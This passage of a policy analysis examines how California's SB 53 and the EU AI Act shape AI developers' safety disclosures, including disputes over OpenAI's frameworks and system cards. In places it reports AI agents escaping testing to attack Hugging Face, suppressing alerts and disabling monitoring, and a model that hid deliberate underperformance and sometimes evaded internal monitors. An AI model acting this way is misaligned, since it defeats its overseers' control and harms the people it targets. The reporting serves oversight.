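Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral's Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would make it a model with systemic risk. It is less clear whether Large 3, released in December 2025, reached the 10^25 threshold. Large 3 activates only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, so Mistral would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

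Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice, so it has promised the AI Office a Model Report for each new model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including Large 4 if it is that large. The public can count only on the training-data summary and perhaps a summary of the Model Report. If Mistral crosses California's threshold while its revenue stays below $500 million, California will require it to publish the seven basic facts but nothing about risk.

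### Capable models outside California's law

The Grok 4.6 card also shows that a compute threshold can be a poor measure of a model's ability. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 48.1% and Grok 4.6 completed 31.9%, though Grok did better on several tests of office work. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with fewer than 10^26 operations, California requires no report on it, even though it outperformed Grok 4.6, which is probably covered, on long programming tasks.

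Better training methods will make such cases more common. If Meta's tenfold reduction in compute held for larger models, a developer could use 10^25 operations to build a model that used to take 10^26, and California would not require a report on it. Some of these models should still fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk.

A foreign company above California's threshold has the same duties as an American one, since the statute does not limit "frontier developer" to companies based in the United States. Enforcing those duties would be harder, because the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the company and then collect the fine. Alibaba has American investors and business interests to protect, but a laboratory in Beijing that only posts model weights online might have no assets in the United States. Its American users could not enforce the law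 either, because SB 53 does not let private parties sue.

### Smaller frontier developers

A start-up can use 10^26 operations to train a model long before it has $500 million in revenue. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs roughly $140 million, which investors might well provide to a company that has no revenue.

A developer that had not regularly published system cards could comply by publishing a page with the seven basic facts. It would not have to disclose whether it had tested the model's ability to help with weapons, or whether it had tested the model at all. Readers therefore learn least from California's report when the developer is a new company, which may have no published record of careful testing and few safety staff.

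According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports can alert officials to a problem after it has happened, but they don't help a customer choose a model.

The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion during 2026 stays in the lighter category until the end of the year. A start-up bought by a large corporation, however, could have to provide the four summaries with its next release.

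The argument for lighter treatment is that a small team should not have to do as much compliance work as a large one. Legislators could have kept the full framework for large developers and still required a short summary from every frontier developer, since a company that spends $140 million on training can afford to write a few pages about its risk tests.

### How EU duties reach open models and Chinese providers

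A provider in Hangzhou that offers a model in the EU has the same basic duties as one in Paris, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU to keep the documentation available for the AI Office. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative. SpaceXAI's representative is in Tallinn.

The open-source exemption covers many of the best-known Chinese models, so their providers only have to meet the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Meta's Llama licence probably does not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

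DeepSeek or Moonshot would lose the exemption if it released an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the company then ignored its duties, the Commission could have the model withdrawn from the EU market, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Officials can more easily reach cloud companies that offer the model in Europe, but those companies did not train it and may be unable to supply the missing information.

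### What Meta and xAI avoided by not signing the whole Code

Because Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, the AI Office has to ask it for information that signatories send at each launch. Meta can also answer in a format that is hard to compare with the reports from OpenAI or Google.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that hasn't signed the Code compare its own measures with the Code's to show that they are adequate, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also count signing in a company's favor when it sets a fine. Meta has apparently decided that not being bound by the Code's detailed commitments is worth the extra scrutiny.

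Meta's refusal to sign has mattered less to public readers than critics might have expected, because its published safety reports explain its launch decisions. Signatories have to explain theirs only in a confidential Model Report.

xAI's partial signature has the opposite effect. It promised the AI Office Model Reports, so officials should know who tested Grok 4.6 even though the public card does not name them. But xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter. A company that builds a product on Grok still has a legal right to the information in Annex XII, but not to the Code's 14-day deadline for further answers.

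### What best explains the change

xAI's documentation has improved since it released Grok 4 without a system card, and Meta now publishes much more about severe risks than it did for Llama. Mistral shows little sign of a similar change. DeepSeek became more open on one occasion, because of peer review rather than regulators. After it submitted its paper on the R1 model to *Nature*, reviewers' comments led it to add information about the training data and safety.

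Legal requirements best explain the additions that match a legal list, such as the languages in the Grok 4.20 card and SpaceXAI's training-data summary. They do not explain why the languages were gone three months later. SpaceXAI may have moved them to another page, or perhaps nobody checked. SB 53 also can't fully explain why xAI started publishing cards in August 2025, because the bill had not yet passed. Public criticism of Grok 4 and the EU duties that began that month are both plausible reasons.

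Customers and competition explain more of the newer cards' content. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and office work, and its buyers want to know how it compares with Claude and GPT. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 pages on coding and office work abilities and 11 on hacking, weapons, refusals and behavior. Competition gives the company a reason to publish any test its models do well on, but much less reason to name an evaluator who found a problem or to say how close a model came to a danger threshold.

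## How legal liability changes what developers write

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked little more than bad press. SB 53 now legally requires large developers to follow their safety policies and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a stronger reason to check what they write, but also a reason to make fewer statements they could be held to.

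### The rules on false statements and broken promises

The main rules are in section 22757.12, as reproduced by Public.Law:

- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it.
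- Every large frontier developer must comply with its framework.

SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers blog posts and interviews as well as the documents the law requires. The word "materially" presumably excludes errors too small to change a reader's view, such as a test score that is off by a tenth of a point.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a weapons test, and a fault in the testing software later turns out to have hidden the model's real ability. If the company had checked the software with ordinary care, it has a good defence. If nobody had read any of the model's answers, the company may have been sincere, but its statement would be hard to call reasonable.

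The good-faith defence covers only statements. If a company skips a safeguard because it honestly misread its own framework, it can argue that it did not mislead anyone about its compliance. But the statute has no similar defence for skipping the safeguard, so the company would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

### What consumer-protection law already covered

States can sue over false safety claims without a law like SB 53. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General filed lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* reports that Florida sued both on 1 June 2026, alleging unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. California's similar statute, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

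SB 53's ban on false statements overlaps heavily with existing law, at least for what a company tells its customers. But the ban covers only catastrophic risk, so consumer law still governs a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every new model for hacking ability, then skips the test for one release and admits this the same day. A deception claim would be weak because the developer told the truth, but it could still be fined for failing to comply with its framework. It could not have avoided this risk by promising nothing, since the law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the ten topics in the statute.

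### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The rules faced a possible first test within weeks. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that level required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its overseers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

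OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had already given this reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could take it to require the safeguards regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

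OpenAI does not claim in the card that it had adequate safeguards of this kind. It had monitored its employees' use of Codex for about five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI writes that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, the type of document it uses to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, a violation would be hard to deny.

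OpenAI interprets the question as whether the model had long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence of this, based on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. It also admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and had not set a firm threshold for it.

The card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated network attacks, the model kept up long sequences of steps, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing problems from OpenAI's own research.

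OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was at that level. For autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have required evidence that ruled the ability out, and OpenAI's substitute tests may not have been good enough to provide it.

The note in the card helps OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework. In the card's introduction, OpenAI says that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there might assume that all of them were in place. OpenAI explains later which safeguards it did not think it needed. That disclosure supports a good-faith defence, but it doesn't show what the framework required.

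OpenAI also avoided a procedural duty by calling the note a clarification. If the note changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it when needed.

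The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. By September, OpenAI accepted that the safeguards applied to its newest model, writing in the GPT-6 Astra card that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even for internal use, "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This explanation mentions both conditions, so it is consistent with OpenAI's February reading.

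### The complaint about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged at least three violations. OpenAI had published cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of the framework's risk tiers.

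OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but those details need not include the tier. Forlini's description is more definite than this text, presenting the framework as a commitment to give every new model a tier from one to three in each of the four risk categories.

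| Risk category | Tiers in the framework | Closest information in the cards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for Astra | Mainly the label |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High in biology and chemistry for both | The label, and a rating for nuclear and radiological risk |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | A rating for AI self-improvement; for Astra, also tests of alignment and monitoring | A conclusion about the whole category |
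| Harmful manipulation | None | No section under that name | OpenAI has not defined a tier to report |

A reader can work out the tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 repeats its definition of High almost word for word, including the phrase about removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Its description of Astra as Critical fits Tier 3, because both concern a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same kind of information under the older names, with High ratings for cybersecurity and biology.

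The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. Under the framework, a Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model could hide deliberate underperformance when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and could "sometimes" evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI published detailed evidence but did not say which tier the model falls in, so readers have to guess whether "sometimes" counts as "reliably" under its framework.

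The framework also makes it hard to argue that there was nothing to report, because OpenAI states in it that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result; otherwise, the framework describes the company's practice inaccurately. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the card's sections on alignment and monitoring are the summary, since the statute does not mention tiers. Those sections could plausibly count as a summary of the assessment, but less plausibly as a summary of its result.

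At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave a small group of trusted partners a preview of GPT-5.6, and it planned more testing during that period. If testing was the main purpose, the preview was not a deployment under SB 53 and needed no report, though OpenAI published a card anyway. Only two of the three alleged violations would then remain.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This doesn't explain why the company created separate tiers and then reported its results under the older system.

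### What California's Attorney General has done

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's main public action against OpenAI since then concerns the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which the company lost control of its agents.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state might still use violations of other statutes to support its claim under that law.

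California's central accusations include that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The state says the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is far below SB 53's maximum. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

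OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The models were still in testing, and most of the law's reporting duties begin at release. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

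The framework rule may not fill this gap. It requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but OpenAI limited what it promised. Its framework says its risk process applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. To use this rule, the state would first have to show that the July tests were among those cases. A claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing does not depend on the framework's wording.

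### Compliance frameworks and voluntary safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one document for legal compliance and another for their voluntary goals. Anthropic separated its Frontier Compliance Framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025, and OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. In February, a dispute arose over what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI now identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law.

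OpenAI's compliance framework covers only models that meet the definitions in California or EU law, which depend largely on training compute. OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework can therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. The compliance framework, however, adds manipulation as a risk category and expands AI self-improvement into the broader category of loss of control.

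The law can make a company return to a subject it had set aside, as happened with manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework. The EU's Code requires signatories to analyse manipulation, and the subject reappeared in OpenAI's compliance framework a year later. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

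Anthropic had a practical reason to keep its documents separate. Its threshold for a catastrophe was far higher than California's, so using the state's definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy would have required it to apply measures designed for huge disasters to much smaller incidents.

Separating the two policies lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it misses one, but the better-known policy may no longer be the binding one. If OpenAI ignored a requirement that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would find it harder to show a violation than in February. The state could still argue that OpenAI made the older policy part of the new one by writing that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices".

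The law can still apply to claims about a voluntary policy, even though the duty to comply with a framework does not. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when it tested a model for weapons risks, the ban on false statements would apply because the claim would be about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Three predictions about wording

If liability changes how developers write, their promises should become vaguer, their definitions more precise and their wording closer to that of the statutes. The table compares earlier texts with texts from 2026.

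| Developer and subject | Earlier wording | Wording in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | Critics understood the policy to require them at High cyber ability | Needed only if the model also has long-range autonomy | Narrower promise, or a clearer one |
| OpenAI: substantial hacking ability | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Nearly the same, with help to "small organizations" and examples added | Slightly more precise |
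| OpenAI: manipulation | No longer a critical risk in the 2025 policy | A category of its own, without tiers | Wider scope, but no clear test |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | AI that could "significantly help" people make them | AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | More specific and harder to reach |
| xAI: languages and contact details | No headings for them in the Grok 4.1 card | Headings close to the statute's in April; gone by July | Legal wording, briefly |

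The prediction that legal liability would make developers' promises vaguer is partly right. Some promises are worded so loosely that a company can hardly break them. OpenAI uses the word "appropriate" more than a dozen times in its 20-page compliance framework, and writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter tests. xAI uses "may" in much the same way for its smaller evaluations.

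But OpenAI makes specific commitments where the law requires them. It commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Both periods come from SB 53. Its six-monthly review of its Model Reports follows the EU's Code. The language is vague mostly where legislators left the content to the company. Exceptions include the promise not to release a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, though OpenAI sets that level.

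Definitions have become more precise where a statute supplies the numbers. OpenAI's compliance framework refers to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. This differs slightly from California's law, which also counts serious injuries. A poisoning that badly injured 60 people and killed none would meet the state's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. However, OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", which leaves room for such cases.

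The easiest change to see is the use of legal wording. For example, OpenAI's loss of control category includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, a list taken from SB 53.

System cards provide weaker evidence of liability's effect on what developers write than frameworks do, because they mostly report what has already happened. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision could reflect legal concern about misleading statements or ordinary scientific caution.

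Five pairs of texts can't establish a trend, and SB 53 is not the only possible cause. OpenAI wrote its compliance framework for the EU as well as California, and Anthropic was revising its whole policy. A better study would collect every promise from several companies' policies before and after 2026 and have readers who don't know the dates sort them as firm or conditional. It would also have to treat voluntary and compliance documents separately, because firm promises could seem to disappear when a company had only moved them to a voluntary document, where breaking them carries no fine.

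### Evidence from reports to investors

Researchers have studied similar changes in the reports that US companies must give investors. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared the sections on business risks from companies that were more and less likely to be sued by shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission made these sections compulsory in 2005. Before that, companies could include such warnings voluntarily to gain some protection against lawsuits over their forecasts.

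While the warnings were voluntary, companies more exposed to lawsuits disclosed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote warnings that were easier to read. After disclosure became compulsory, the gap narrowed because the less exposed companies improved. This supports the idea that a legal duty helps most where voluntary reporting was poor. It also suggests that the threat of lawsuits can encourage disclosure when a warning protects the company that gives it. SB 53 offers a weaker incentive of this kind, since a candid caveat can help show that a statement was reasonable.

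Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. They found that the reports became longer and more repetitive, with more standard phrases and less specific information. New accounting and securities rules explained most of the added length, and three topics, one of them risk warnings, accounted for nearly all of it.

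Disclosure rules can also change what companies do. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a US rule that made listed companies include mine-safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already public elsewhere. The affected mines had 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries than mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. An AI developer might likewise test more carefully once the law requires it to report the results, even if it had published such results before.

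The comparison with annual reports is limited because SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, while thousands of listed companies file annual reports. Shareholders can also sue over misleading annual reports, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Developers may therefore feel less pressure to fill their reports with defensive language, but also less pressure to make them accurate.

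### Whether liability makes statements more reliable

The argument for liability is that a developer could now be fined for a careless or dishonest claim. The good-faith exception may cover an honest mistake, such as the statement about a staff survey that METR found inaccurate in Anthropic's February risk report. But a company that could be fined has more reason to check the survey answers before publishing such a statement.

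Binding frameworks also make outside checks easier. The Midas Project based its complaint about risk tiers on a comparison of OpenAI's public promise with three public system cards, and it needed no leaked documents. Even if OpenAI complied with the law, the comparison exposed a gap in its reporting on loss of control, and the company had to respond.

The opposing argument is that companies will protect themselves by promising and admitting less. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards others judge them by, and seem to set their commitments aside when these conflict with a release. The group campaigns on this issue, but the conditional language in OpenAI's compliance framework supports its concern.

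A developer's disclosures can also be used as evidence against it in court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to investigate such problems privately. Yet OpenAI moved towards more disclosure while under scrutiny, promising in September to report misaligned behavior "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

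Both arguments are partly right because they concern different kinds of statement. Liability should improve statements of fact, such as test scores or the number of employees surveyed, because the developer has to get them right. It does less for promises about future conduct, because the developer chooses how much to promise. In February, OpenAI disclosed the limits of its monitoring in detail but adopted the narrower reading of its own commitment.

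SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat, because a framework must describe the developer's approach to every required topic. If a framework says only that the company "may" consult experts, the Attorney General could argue that it does not describe how the company uses them. If a court agreed, developers would have to make commitments specific enough that a violation could be identified.
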